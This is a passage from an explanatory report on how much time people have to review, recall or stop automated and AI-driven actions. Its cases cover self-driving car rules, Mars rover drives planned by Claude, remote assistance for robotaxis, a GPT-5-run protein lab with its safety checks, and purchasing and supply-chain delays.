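After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre without waiting the ten seconds. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, so the rules allow speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes to reach a safer place to stop.

A car also cannot wait ten seconds when another vehicle cuts in front of it, and the rules leave that response to the software. If the intruding vehicle has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact exceeds

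**v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s**

Here v is the speed at which the gap is closing. The first term comes from the stopping-distance formula, with braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for delay. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car has to handle an intrusion that occurs 1.2 seconds before impact. A person with a 1.5-second response would need 2.3 seconds. If the driver tries to switch the system off during such an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay the switch-off until the danger has passed.

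Newer rules also require the car to stop itself if nobody takes over. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. They cover both driverless cars and cars that rely on a person as a fallback. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, cars that rely on a person must confirm that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring themselves to a safe, controlled state if nobody responds. China published a national standard with a similar requirement in July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

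### Task plans and slow machines

People have enough time to intervene at the task-planning layer. For example, a hospital robot might plan a 12-step supply round in 20 seconds and take 15 minutes to carry it out. A nurse can read the plan in a minute and notice that step 9 sends saline to the wrong ward. If the steps take equally long, step 9 begins ten minutes into the round, so a nurse who spots the mistake five minutes after the robot sets off can still cancel the delivery.

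The nurse cannot tell from the plan whether someone will step out of a doorway during step 3. A plan such as "drive to ward 4" leaves the exact path and speed to the layers below. Approving it is safe only if someone has already set limits for those layers, such as a lower speed near doorways, areas the robot may not enter, and a distance at which it stops automatically. People can spend days setting these limits and test them in an empty corridor.

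A person can stop a movement in time if the machine is slow enough. With 1 m of free space, the warehouse robot could travel at 1.8 m/s if its sensor triggered the stop, but only 0.6 m/s if it relied on a supervisor who responds in 1.5 seconds. To respond that quickly, the supervisor has to be watching, with the stop button within reach. If the supervisor needs ten seconds to look up from another screen and understand the scene, even a robot moving at 0.25 m/s will travel 2.5 m in that time. Supervising from another building adds the time it takes to transmit the video and the stop command.

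A stop button is still useful on fast machines. A packing robot that crushes one carton every eight seconds finishes each bad movement before anyone can react, but a worker who presses the button within 15 seconds saves most of the cartons on the pallet.

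## Distant machines: when the stop command is delayed too

A person supervising a distant machine sees its mistakes late and stops them late, because the picture and the stop command both take time to travel. This *transmission delay* is a fraction of a second each way for a car on a mobile network, but can be about 20 minutes each way for a rover on Mars.

The four-hour wait at the fish farm's hand-operated valve gave people time to intervene because a phone call could reach the crew before they reached the valve. A delay caused by distance does not give people that time. A stop command sent to Mars travels at the speed of light, as does the earlier command it is meant to cancel, so it cannot arrive first.

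Let δ be the one-way signal time. For someone on Earth, the actuation latency is δ plus the time the machine takes to act once the command arrives (ℓ). The stop latency is δ plus the time the machine takes to stop (s). The recall condition becomes

**R + δ + s ≤ H + δ + ℓ**

A stop command takes as long to reach Mars as the command it is meant to stop, so the signal time cancels out. If someone objects a minute after transmission, the stop command arrives a minute after the original, however long the journey, which is too late if the rover acts on arrival. Engineers can create a recall window by ordering the rover to start two hours after the command arrives, since those two hours count toward the actuation delay ℓ.

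If the AI plans on board the machine, the plan takes δ to reach the person and the stop command takes δ to return, so a recall requires 2δ + R + s ≤ H + ℓ. A halt also takes an extra 2δ, wherever the AI is, because news of the fault has to reach someone before they can send the stop command back.

### Moving and waiting

Engineers studied this problem before anyone had landed a working machine on the Moon. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had people grasp a small block with a remote gripper that could move in two directions. The gripper responded either immediately or after 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. The operators could see it clearly, so the delay was their only handicap.

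Continuous steering works badly under such a delay. By the time an operator sees the gripper reach the block, three more seconds of movement commands are already on their way. The operators therefore made one move, waited to see the result and then made a correction, a strategy now known as *move and wait*. They did this so consistently that their times could be predicted from how they performed without a delay. The formula in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* simplifies to

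**T = T₀ + N(t_r + t_d) + t_d**

With a delay, a remote grasping task takes T₀ + N(t_r + t_d) + t_d, where T₀ is the time the task takes without a delay, N is the number of corrective moves, t_r is the operator's reaction time and t_d is the delay. The last t_d is the wait for the grasp itself. If the operator reacts in 0.2 seconds, a task that normally takes 5 seconds and needs three corrections takes 9.6 seconds with a one-second delay and 18.4 seconds with a 3.2-second delay.

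In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by recording it on videotape and running the tape to a second machine 67 cm away. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate over a peg. Black chose short tasks because long ones had tired people too much in preliminary trials. The move-and-wait strategy still worked, and completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay lengthened the precise final placement most.

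Each wait also lets the operator check the actual result of one move before allowing the next. But this requires surroundings that stay still in the meantime, so it works for handling a wooden block but not for driving in traffic.

### Supervisory control

Every wait takes a full round trip, so distant work goes faster when the operator waits less often. In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan described *supervisory control*, in which a person sends a goal, such as "grasp the block", and the machine makes the small corrections using its own sensors. The fast loop of sensing and correcting runs on the machine, without transmission delay, while the person runs a slower loop of choosing a goal, seeing the outcome and choosing the next.

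If the machine in the example corrects itself as quickly as a person working without delay, the task takes 5 seconds plus one 3.2-second wait, or 8.2 seconds instead of 18.4. Supervisory control also helps when the machine is nearby, because a gripper can tighten on a slipping object before a person notices. As with the hospital robot's task plan, though, the person approves the goal but not the movements.

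### A stop from Earth

Suppose a rover is driving at 2 m a minute and a signal takes 12 minutes each way, about as long as light takes to travel the average distance to Mars, 225 million km. If a wheel starts to sink, the first sign reaches Earth 12 minutes later. Even if an engineer responds instantly, the stop command arrives 24 minutes after the wheel started to sink, and by then the rover has driven another 48 m.

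| Time to decide on Earth | Distance driven, 12-minute signal | Distance driven, 20-minute signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 m | 80 m |
| 10 minutes | 68 m | 100 m |
| 1 hour | 168 m | 200 m |

The warehouse robot in the stopping-distance example was 60 times as fast as the rover, yet its supervisor could stop it within 4 m. Better brakes would barely shorten the rover's stopping distance, since it covers practically all of that distance before the stop command arrives.

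A stop command from Earth can work only if the point of no return is more than 24 minutes away. A rover in soft sand may get stuck sooner than that. In 2009, the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. A rover has to detect such a danger itself and stop when it reaches a limit that engineers have set in advance, such as a maximum tilt or amount of wheel slip.

### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

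For 28 years, human planners have mapped routes for NASA's Mars rovers using *waypoints*, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions, usually no more than 100 m apart. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the Perseverance rover, used Anthropic's Claude generative AI models to create the waypoints for two routes the rover drove on 8 and 10 December 2025 (NASA JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026).

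The AI worked on Earth. It analysed images taken from Mars orbit and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through JPL's digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The simulation tested whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. It also projected the rover's position along the route to predict hazards.

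The engineers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than orbital images did. Claude had not seen these photographs, so the rover drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments. Unlike the fish farm's manager, the rover drivers could check the plan against evidence the AI had not used.

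Perseverance drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second. Both drives succeeded, but two is a small sample, and people had already corrected the routes.

The second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of 98 m an hour. According to Anthropic, a signal took about 20 minutes to reach the rover, so even if people on Earth had responded instantly to news of a fault, their stop command would have arrived about 40 minutes after the fault occurred. The rover would have travelled about 66 m in that time. If the fault had occurred in the last quarter of the drive, the rover would have finished before the command arrived.

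Driving by the move-and-wait method would have been safer but very slow. If the drivers had covered the 246 m in ten-metre steps and waited 40 minutes after each, the waits alone would have taken more than 16 hours.

### Why people review the plan before transmission

The rover stays parked until the engineers transmit a plan, so the only loss from a longer review is driving time. They can reject the plan, simulate it again or ask a colleague, but once they send it, these options disappear or become much slower. Their approval also stays valid longer than most, because the terrain rarely changes overnight and nobody else is altering it.

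The rover still makes some decisions itself after the review. Its AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints, using what is visible from its current position. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes an animation that shows the mission's planners why the rover chose one path over another. They see it only after the drive, so they can use it to improve the next plan but not to change that drive.

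The engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route. They could spend the hours saved on review, like the water utility with its pumping schedule, but Anthropic expects operators to fit in more drives. JPL roboticist Vandi Verma looks forward to drives of a kilometre or more with less work for operators. At the speed of the December drive, a kilometre would take about ten hours. One approval would then cover four times as much ground as it did in December.

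### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless cars have much shorter transmission delays, but they move much faster and share the road with people. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the staff who assist their vehicles remotely. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), gives the delays the companies disclosed. The last column of the table adds how far a car moving at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) would travel during the signal's round trip.

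| Company | Typical one-way delay | Distance during a round trip |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 3.0–4.2 m |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 4.5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 6.0 m |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | 7.5 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | 5.7 m |

May Mobility's worst-case delay was 500 ms one way, and Zoox's was 333 ms. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. No US federal standard limits the delay, and Markey's office announced a bill that would set one.

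Waymo and the senator's office disagree about whether distance matters. Waymo points out that its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay, while the senator's office points to the slower connection from the Philippines. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in an optical fibre, so 1,000 miles adds only 8 ms. Crossing the Pacific, roughly 12,000 km, adds about 60 ms, which would explain more than half of the extra 100 ms on the Philippines connection.

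In either case, the person takes longer to respond than the signal takes to travel. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds adds 22 m of travel at this speed, so remote staff could not prevent a sudden collision even with a perfect connection.

A slow connection also makes continuous steering difficult. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* reports that delays above 200 ms impair remote drivers and push them towards moving, then waiting, which is hardly possible in traffic. The senator's office cites research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no equivalent threshold for giving advice.

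The companies therefore use a form of supervisory control in which the car usually sends a request when it needs help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that staff answer specific requests and the car can reject their advice. The car keeps driving itself while it waits and, according to Waymo's letter to the senator, resolves most requests before anyone replies. If nobody answers, the vehicle has to reach safety without help. For example, one of Aurora's driverless lorries would pull off the motorway, according to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

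Direct remote control is still an exception, used only at speeds low enough to make the delay tolerable. Tesla says in its letter that remote staff may take over as a last resort when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. If the signals take half a second and the person takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car travels 1.8 m at 2 mph and 8.9 m at 10 mph before it begins to respond. Waymo has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a fast lane, but as of February 2026 they had used it only in training.

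### How many cars one person can help

Waymo treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, but it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. It provided 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour per assistant. Neither figure measures workload, which depends on how often the vehicles request help, and all seven companies refused to disclose that.

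Such a ratio works when requests are short and arrive independently. But a power cut that darkens traffic lights could make 300 cars ask for help at once. If each answer takes 20 seconds, 70 assistants need five rounds to answer them all, and the last cars wait 80 seconds before anyone looks at their requests. According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can prevent such a backlog by bringing in more of them or reducing the number of robotaxis available.

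### When the advice is wrong

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

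The NTSB published this account before determining the cause, so the assistant may have seen an outdated picture. But the car was stopped, so the assistant could have looked for several more seconds. The car's ability to reject advice offered little protection here. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but this car had sent the question about the bus because it needed help interpreting the scene. A second assistant could have checked the answer while the car waited, which would have added only a short delay.

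## Laboratory automation: effects over hours and days

A laboratory robot can empty a pipette in a second, but the reaction this starts may take hours or days. An AI system that designs experiments therefore spends most of its time waiting for results, and people have far longer to check its work than when an AI controls a car or a web server. How much they can still change depends on which step the experiment has reached.

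OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, published a detailed account of such a project in February 2026. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find cheaper recipes for *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins without growing living cells. The two main ingredients are lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, and DNA that encodes the protein.

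In six months, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes on over 580 plates. Six rounds of design accounted for 480 of the plates. The best recipe made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

### From design to result

Each plate is a plastic tray with 384 small wells. GPT-5 designed 78 recipes per plate, and the robots made each recipe in four wells. The remaining wells held controls and samples of known concentration.

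| Step | Who or what does it | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse results and design plates | GPT-5 | About 1 hour per cycle |
| Check the format and translate it into robot instructions | Software | – |
| Prepare reagents | Staff | For lysate, a night of cell growth and then a fermentation |
| Load the machines | Staff | – |
| Dispense the ingredients | Robots | Ends with a 30-second shake |
| Check that the lysate and known samples are present | Plate reader | – |
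| Incubate | Incubator | Usually 20 hours, sometimes 6 or up to 30 |
| Measure the protein | Plate reader | Data available as soon as the reading ends |

GPT-5's one-hour design time comes from Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, so designing the plates instantly would have shortened a round by only about 0.2%. The 20-hour incubation took about 4% of a round. Much of the remaining time presumably went into preparing reagents and running 48 to 128 plates per round on machines that other projects also used.

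Human review adds little delay when rounds are this slow. A full day of review before each of the last three rounds would have lengthened them by about 5%. A reviewer spending ten minutes on each of the 480 plates would have needed 80 hours over six months, or about three hours a week. The work would have come in bursts, though, because the 128 plates of the final round alone would have taken 21 hours.

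The team checked the format with Pydantic, a software library that compares data with a set of rules. The check covered the plate layout, the controls, the number of copies, the stock of each reagent and the permitted volumes. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed. Ginkgo's staff had written the robot protocols, so GPT-5 could decide what went into the wells but not how the machines moved.

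### What people still did

Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty says in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) that "setting up the overall scientific objective and experimental guardrails was done by humans." People also stepped in throughout the six months.

| When | What people did |
|---|---|
| Before the first round | Chose the goal, wrote the robot protocols and set the rules for the format check |
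| Every round | Prepared reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and monitored the laboratory remotely |
| During the first round | Reformulated stock solutions that the robots dispensed unevenly |
| After the second round | Bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| Before the fourth round | Changed the DNA design, improved the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the previous record-holders' paper |
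| After the fourth round | Retested the best recipes by hand in larger tubes |
| For the sixth round | Wrote criteria for scoring GPT-5's reasoning |
| After a faulty design | Tightened the format check |

GPT-5 noted in its laboratory notebook that copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40% in early results. The problem was with the stock solutions, and no review of GPT-5's plans would have revealed it. Staff then tested the solutions by hand, diluted some and changed others to stop solids from forming. The typical variation fell to 17%.

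Cost fell most in the fourth round, when GPT-5 received its new tools and the staff's better ingredients at the same time. The study therefore cannot show how much of the saving came from the model.

Two faulty designs passed the format check. In one, GPT-5 changed a fixed buffer volume to make room for more ingredients, which overfilled the wells. In the other, its code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units. Each well on that plate contained only glucose and ribose, and no protein formed. The check tested whether a robot could make the plate, but not whether the recipe made sense. A biologist would probably have spotted the second mistake quickly, though it wasted only one plate and a day in the incubator.

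Smith and colleagues report finding both faults after the plates had run. Scientific American gives a different account of what seems to be the first incident. In its account, GPT-5 specified a negative amount of water, and technicians noticed but ran the plate anyway at a slightly larger volume. If that account is right, the technicians had a chance to cancel the run and decided the mistake was harmless.

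### Fast steps inside slow experiments

Robots fill a Ginkgo plate in a fixed order: the buffer and other cheap ingredients first, then the DNA, and finally the lysate. In the record recipe, everything except lysate and DNA cost about $26 of the $422, so a person who cancels before the last two steps loses only some salts and sugars and saves roughly 94% of the money. The result arrives 20 hours after the last step, but cancelling even a minute into that wait is too late to recover the lysate.

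The halt condition therefore has to hold for each step, however long the whole experiment takes. Suppose a robot is about to use the last 50 microlitres of a patient's tumour sample in the wrong test. The test takes four days, but the robot draws up and dispenses the sample in three seconds. A technician who needs ten seconds to react cannot save it, so the robot has to request approval before the pipette enters the tube.

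Reactions that release heat can leave as little room for error. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety framework for *self-driving laboratories*, in which AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. In its main example, an AI planner orders a robot to inject all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicts that the temperature will spike to 300°C, the safety software rejects the command, and the planner instead proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

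Adding a reactant slowly gives the cooling system time to remove the heat it releases. Suppose the reactant releases enough heat to warm a mixture by 300°C if none escapes, and the cooling system can remove enough to cool it by 15°C a minute. If the robot adds the reactant evenly over 30 minutes and it reacts on contact, the heat released would warm the mixture by only 10°C a minute, so the cooling system keeps up. If the robot adds all of the reactant at once and it reacts in one minute, the reaction releases heat 20 times as fast as the cooling system can remove it.

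Slow addition also lets a person stop the pump partway through. Stopping it after six minutes keeps 80% of the reactant out of the vessel. This protects the person only if the reactant is used up as it arrives, because otherwise it can build up and react later. Stopping the pump helps less when it is adding a catalyst, as in the *Safe-SDL* illustration, because the catalyst already in the vessel keeps working.

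Some processes happen too fast for a person to stop. Flash Joule heating, which makes materials with a burst of electric current, can reach temperatures above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For such processes, *Safe-SDL* recommends limiting the available energy in advance and fitting passive devices, such as a disk that bursts when the pressure gets too high.

### Limits, simulations and approvals

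Under *Safe-SDL*, engineers first define the permitted temperatures, pressures, volumes and chemical combinations. When the AI requests an action, the software reserves the equipment and simulates the whole path from the current state to the target, because a mixture can overheat briefly on the way to a safe temperature. It sends the command only if the simulation stays within the limits. Sensors then monitor the action, and the software aborts it if the readings differ too much from the prediction.

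A further safeguard, the *control barrier function*, runs on the device and restricts how quickly the system can approach a limit. If the limit is 80°C and T is the current temperature, a simple version is

**rate of warming ≤ γ × (80°C − T)**

With γ set to 0.1 per minute, the rule lets the reactor warm by up to 5°C a minute at 30°C, but only 1°C a minute at 70°C. If the AI's command would exceed the limit, the controller makes the smallest correction that satisfies the rule. But once a reaction produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it, no command will satisfy the rule.

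Ren, Tan and colleagues (2026) present PUDA, a system that sits between AI agents and laboratory devices. Agents can use only commands that engineers have reviewed, such as dispensing a given volume, and cannot rewrite the control code during an experiment. Before a command reaches a device, PUDA checks that it exists and that its values are within the allowed range.

A laboratory can also have PUDA wait for human approval before commands that move instruments, apply voltage, heat a reactor or use up samples. Each laboratory remains responsible for its own *interlocks*, which physically prevent dangerous states, for example by cutting power to a heater when someone opens its door.

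Requiring a person to approve every command that uses up material would be unworkable on a Ginkgo plate. If each of the plate's 312 test reactions needs a dozen additions, the person would have to give 3,744 approvals. At 20 seconds each, these would take about 21 hours, slightly longer than the incubation, and would encourage approval by habit. It makes more sense for the person to approve the whole plate once and give separate approval only for using scarce samples or running dangerous reactions.

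### What has been tested

*Safe-SDL* is mostly a proposal. Its first version leaves results from real deployments for later and gives no measurements for the catalyst example. The framework would let a laboratory move from constant human monitoring to autonomy within set limits, typically after hundreds of operations without an incident. That is a modest standard, since 300 operations without an incident rule out only incident rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At four operations a day, a 1% rate would mean an incident every 25 days on average.

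PUDA already runs in several laboratories that handle samples, make materials and test devices. Ren and colleagues do not report how many dangerous commands it has stopped or missed, and they have not yet built its simulator.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system that Google researchers tested on a real pipetting robot. VERID keeps a virtual copy of the robot's workspace, and every block of commands must be simulated there before the robot runs it. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The simulator rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent switched to seven tips for mixing and took its samples in two groups of four.

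The simulator tracks volumes and positions but doesn't model all liquid behavior. In another test, each dilution step should have halved a dye's concentration, but most steps reduced it only by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. The agent noticed the discrepancy in the measurements and suspected poor mixing. A person then watched the video and saw dye settling at the bottom of the wells and some pipette tips pressed against the well floors.

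These tests used food colouring and water, so they provide good evidence about collisions and empty wells but little about hazardous chemistry.

### Four places for a checkpoint

A person can usefully intervene at four moments in an experiment like Ginkgo's.

| Checkpoint | What the person can check | What a rejection wastes |
|---|---|---|
| Batch approval, before staff prepare reagents | Whether the recipes make sense and justify the materials | About an hour of AI design |
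| Release to the robots | Whether the right materials are loaded and nothing has changed since approval | Some prepared reagents |
| Review during incubation | Whether early readings look normal and later plates should go ahead | The materials already in the plate |
| Release of data to the next round | Whether the experiment measured what it was supposed to measure | Time, and perhaps a repeat of the measurement |

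Rejecting an experiment wastes the least at batch approval, and automation can leave people more time for that decision. According to NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, Shetty used to rush through experimental designs to leave time for pipetting, but now spends longer on them because robots can pipette overnight.

An approved plan needs a fresh check before its release to the robots, because someone may have moved a plate or used up a reagent since the approval. VERID repeats its simulation at this point with the current state of the workspace. If a person must also approve the release, they should do so before staff thaw the frozen lysate.

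A pause at the wrong moment can spoil the experiment. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates incubated for up to 30 hours instead of 20, and the team later gave GPT-5 the actual times so it could account for them. If a plate waits overnight for someone's approval after the robots have added the lysate, the experiment is no longer the one GPT-5 designed. Software can make some pauses safer by recording exactly where the robot stopped. When a communication failure interrupted one of the VERID tests, the agent resumed from that point without repeating the three dyes it had finished.

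Once a plate is incubating, people can do little to save it, but they can protect the plates that follow. If the reading before incubation shows that the lysate is missing, the same fault may affect the next plate within minutes. The last three rounds averaged about four plates a day, so a person who waited 20 hours for the final result could lose about three more plates.

The long incubation also makes it easier to have people present for the fast steps. If the robots add the lysate at two in the afternoon, the plate is ready at ten the next morning. Staff can watch both the dispensing and the measurement during working hours, and only the incubation runs overnight.

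Mistakes in the data can waste the whole next round. A Chinese news report on Google's project, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), describes a screen involving the protein myoglobin. The AI system appeared to have found a better molecule until a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. *Safe-SDL* describes a case in which a by-product had the same mass as the intended chemical. The instrument could not tell them apart, so the system continued with the next reactions and produced a complex mixture.

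Repeated measurements can agree and still be wrong, so agreement alone is not enough to release data. In another VERID test, dye left inside the pipette tips added about 41% to the intended volume every time. The agent found the cause by changing which tips it used for mixing and seeing the error move with them. A reviewer should therefore ask which controls would have exposed a consistent error. Spending an hour on that question would add little to a 20-day round.

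AI agents can do part of this review. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that ran chemical measurements within limits that people set. It ranked the candidate chemicals for making a dye in the same order as a conventional analysis program, and chemists confirmed its judgement about which experiments had failed. In a simulation that replayed the stored data, the agent found the best option in every run that allowed at least eight measurements. People could therefore have limited how much sample it used and still got the result.

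### Ordered DNA

Some experiments need materials that the laboratory does not have, and ordering them gives people another chance to intervene. GPT-5 suggested so many new reagents that Ginkgo's team asked GPT-5 to rank them, and then they bought the ones they could find commercially. GPT-5 could not use any of these reagents until a person had ordered them.

Ordering synthetic DNA leaves more time to intervene than ordering a reagent from a warehouse because the supplier has to make the DNA. Suppose a supplier needs one day to screen an order for dangerous sequences, six days to make the DNA and two to deliver it. The laboratory might be able to cancel free of charge on the first day. After that it would have to pay, but for another eight days it could still decide not to use the DNA. Several 20-hour experiments could finish in that time, and their results may show that the DNA is no longer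 needed.

The supplier screens for dangerous DNA but does not check whether the DNA suits the experiment. This screening also does not cover DNA that a laboratory makes itself, as Ginkgo did with the first copies of its test DNA. To cover such DNA, Delley and colleagues propose software that recognises when a robot protocol would produce new DNA or RNA and sends the sequence to a screening service before the robot starts. They have not yet built this part of VERID. They also want the screening to consider what a sequence does, because an AI-designed sequence can work like a dangerous one without closely resembling it.

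The deadline for cancelling an order for a dangerous sequence is the start of synthesis, however long delivery takes. Once the material exists, someone has to secure and destroy it.

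## Purchasing and logistics: effects over days and weeks

An AI purchasing agent can compare suppliers and send an order in under a minute, but the goods may take two weeks to arrive. A person can stop the delivery for most of that time but usually has to pay to do so, and the charge rises while the order is still moving through the supplier's warehouse.

### What it costs to cancel

In a hypothetical example, an agent orders 500 desk lamps for €10,000 at ten in the morning, when the shop needs only 50.

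| Step | Time since the order | Cost of cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier accepts the order | 1 hour | Nothing |
| Daily cut-off, when the warehouse receives its picking list | 6 hours | Nothing until this moment |
| Staff or robots pick and pack the lamps | 6 hours to 2 days | €300 to put them back |
| Dispatch and transit | 2 to 14 days | €1,500 to turn the shipment round |
| Receipt | 14 days | €2,500 for return freight, inspection and restocking |
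| Shop staff unpack the lamps | After 14 days | Up to €10,000, less what the lamps fetch second-hand |

The lamps arrive 14 days after the order, but the buyer can cancel for free only in the first six hours. L in the recall condition is therefore six hours for a buyer who will not pay to cancel and two days for one who accepts a €300 fee.

The time of day also affects how long people have to recall an order for free. The supplier's cut-off is 16:00, so an order sent at 15:55 leaves them five minutes, while one sent at 16:05 leaves almost 24 hours.

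The cost of cancelling rises faster for goods made to order. Once the supplier has printed the shop's logo on 500 lamps, it can't sell them to anyone else, so cancelling can cost nearly the full price even before the lamps ship.

### Frozen schedules

Factories set a similar deadline for changes to their own plans. A *frozen horizon*, or planning time fence, is a period starting today during which the production schedule may not change without authorisation. In a furniture factory with a two-week frozen horizon, planning software can rearrange week three and later without approval, but a planner has to approve any change to the first two weeks.

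The rule exists because a small change affects other people's work. If the software moves production of 100 tables a week earlier, the factory needs 400 legs a week sooner, and the supplier may not have made them yet. An agent that replans every ten minutes could change the schedule 144 times a day. A time fence limits these changes to weeks that nobody has started preparing for.

This stability leaves the factory less able to respond to late orders, so it needs more stock. If demand varies independently from week to week with a standard deviation of 20 tables, the standard deviation of total demand is 28 tables over two weeks and 57 over eight. Freezing eight weeks instead of two therefore roughly doubles the stock needed to cover the uncertainty. Planners accept the extra stock when overtime, express freight and half-finished products would cost more.

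A human decision matters most just before a week's schedule is frozen. If the factory freezes one more week every Friday, the planner can review that week's schedule on Friday, no matter how many versions the agent has produced. Objecting later would disrupt work that has already begun. The planner also decides when to make exceptions, such as for an urgent order that is worth the disruption.

The frozen horizon must also cover the suppliers' delivery times. If table legs take three weeks to arrive, a two-week horizon lets the agent cancel a batch of tables whose legs are already on the way.

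### Counting the orders on the way

*Little's law*, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number of actions in progress:

**number outstanding = rate × delay**

In any steady process, the amount on order equals the rate of delivery times the average delay, however much individual delays vary. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, gives the example of a retailer who wants 1,000 items a week from a supplier with a six-week delivery time and so has to keep 6,000 items on order.

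An AI agent that places 200 orders a day with 14-day delivery has 2,800 orders outstanding before the first one arrives. If the supplier allows free cancellation for one day, a person can cancel only the latest 200, or about 7%, without charge, and the other 2,600 are commitments. At €50 an order, the agent has promised to spend €140,000, although each order is small enough to pass most approval limits. If suppliers bill on delivery, the bank balance will not have changed yet.

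### The beer game

People often neglect goods they have ordered but not yet received, even when they know about them. In the *beer distribution game*, a management exercise from MIT, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next company up the chain. The factory decides how much to brew instead. New beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes a customer costs $1.00.

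Sterman (*Modeling Managerial Behavior*, 1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. Customers bought four cases a week at first, then eight from week 5. Only the retailers could see what customers bought, and the players were not supposed to talk to each other.

That one change in demand caused large swings. Stocks ran out and players ordered more. Backlogs peaked at an average of 35 cases, typically between weeks 20 and 25. Then the delayed beer arrived, and stocks rose to an average peak of 40 cases. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

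Sterman found that a version of the same rule explained most of the players' decisions:

**order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)**

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. α is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. Both should be 1, but the average β was 0.34, and only five players counted more than two-thirds of what they had on order.

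One factory player ordered about two-thirds of the missing beer (α = 0.65) three weeks in a row before any of it arrived, without counting the beer already on order (β = 0). Sterman compares such behaviour to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter walks past. The player later had 69 cases in stock.

Most players blamed their customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, most drew a steep rise and fall, although demand had stayed at eight cases since week 5. A manager who makes the same mistake will ask for better forecasts, even though a count of open orders would help more.

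Sterman discarded about three-quarters of the original games because of errors in the players' records. The discarded games tended to have slightly higher costs, so the remaining ones probably understate the problem. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that orders still swung more widely further up the supply chain even when every player knew the distribution of customer demand. In some later experiments that Sterman reviews, players ignored goods on order even when the screen or board displayed them prominently.

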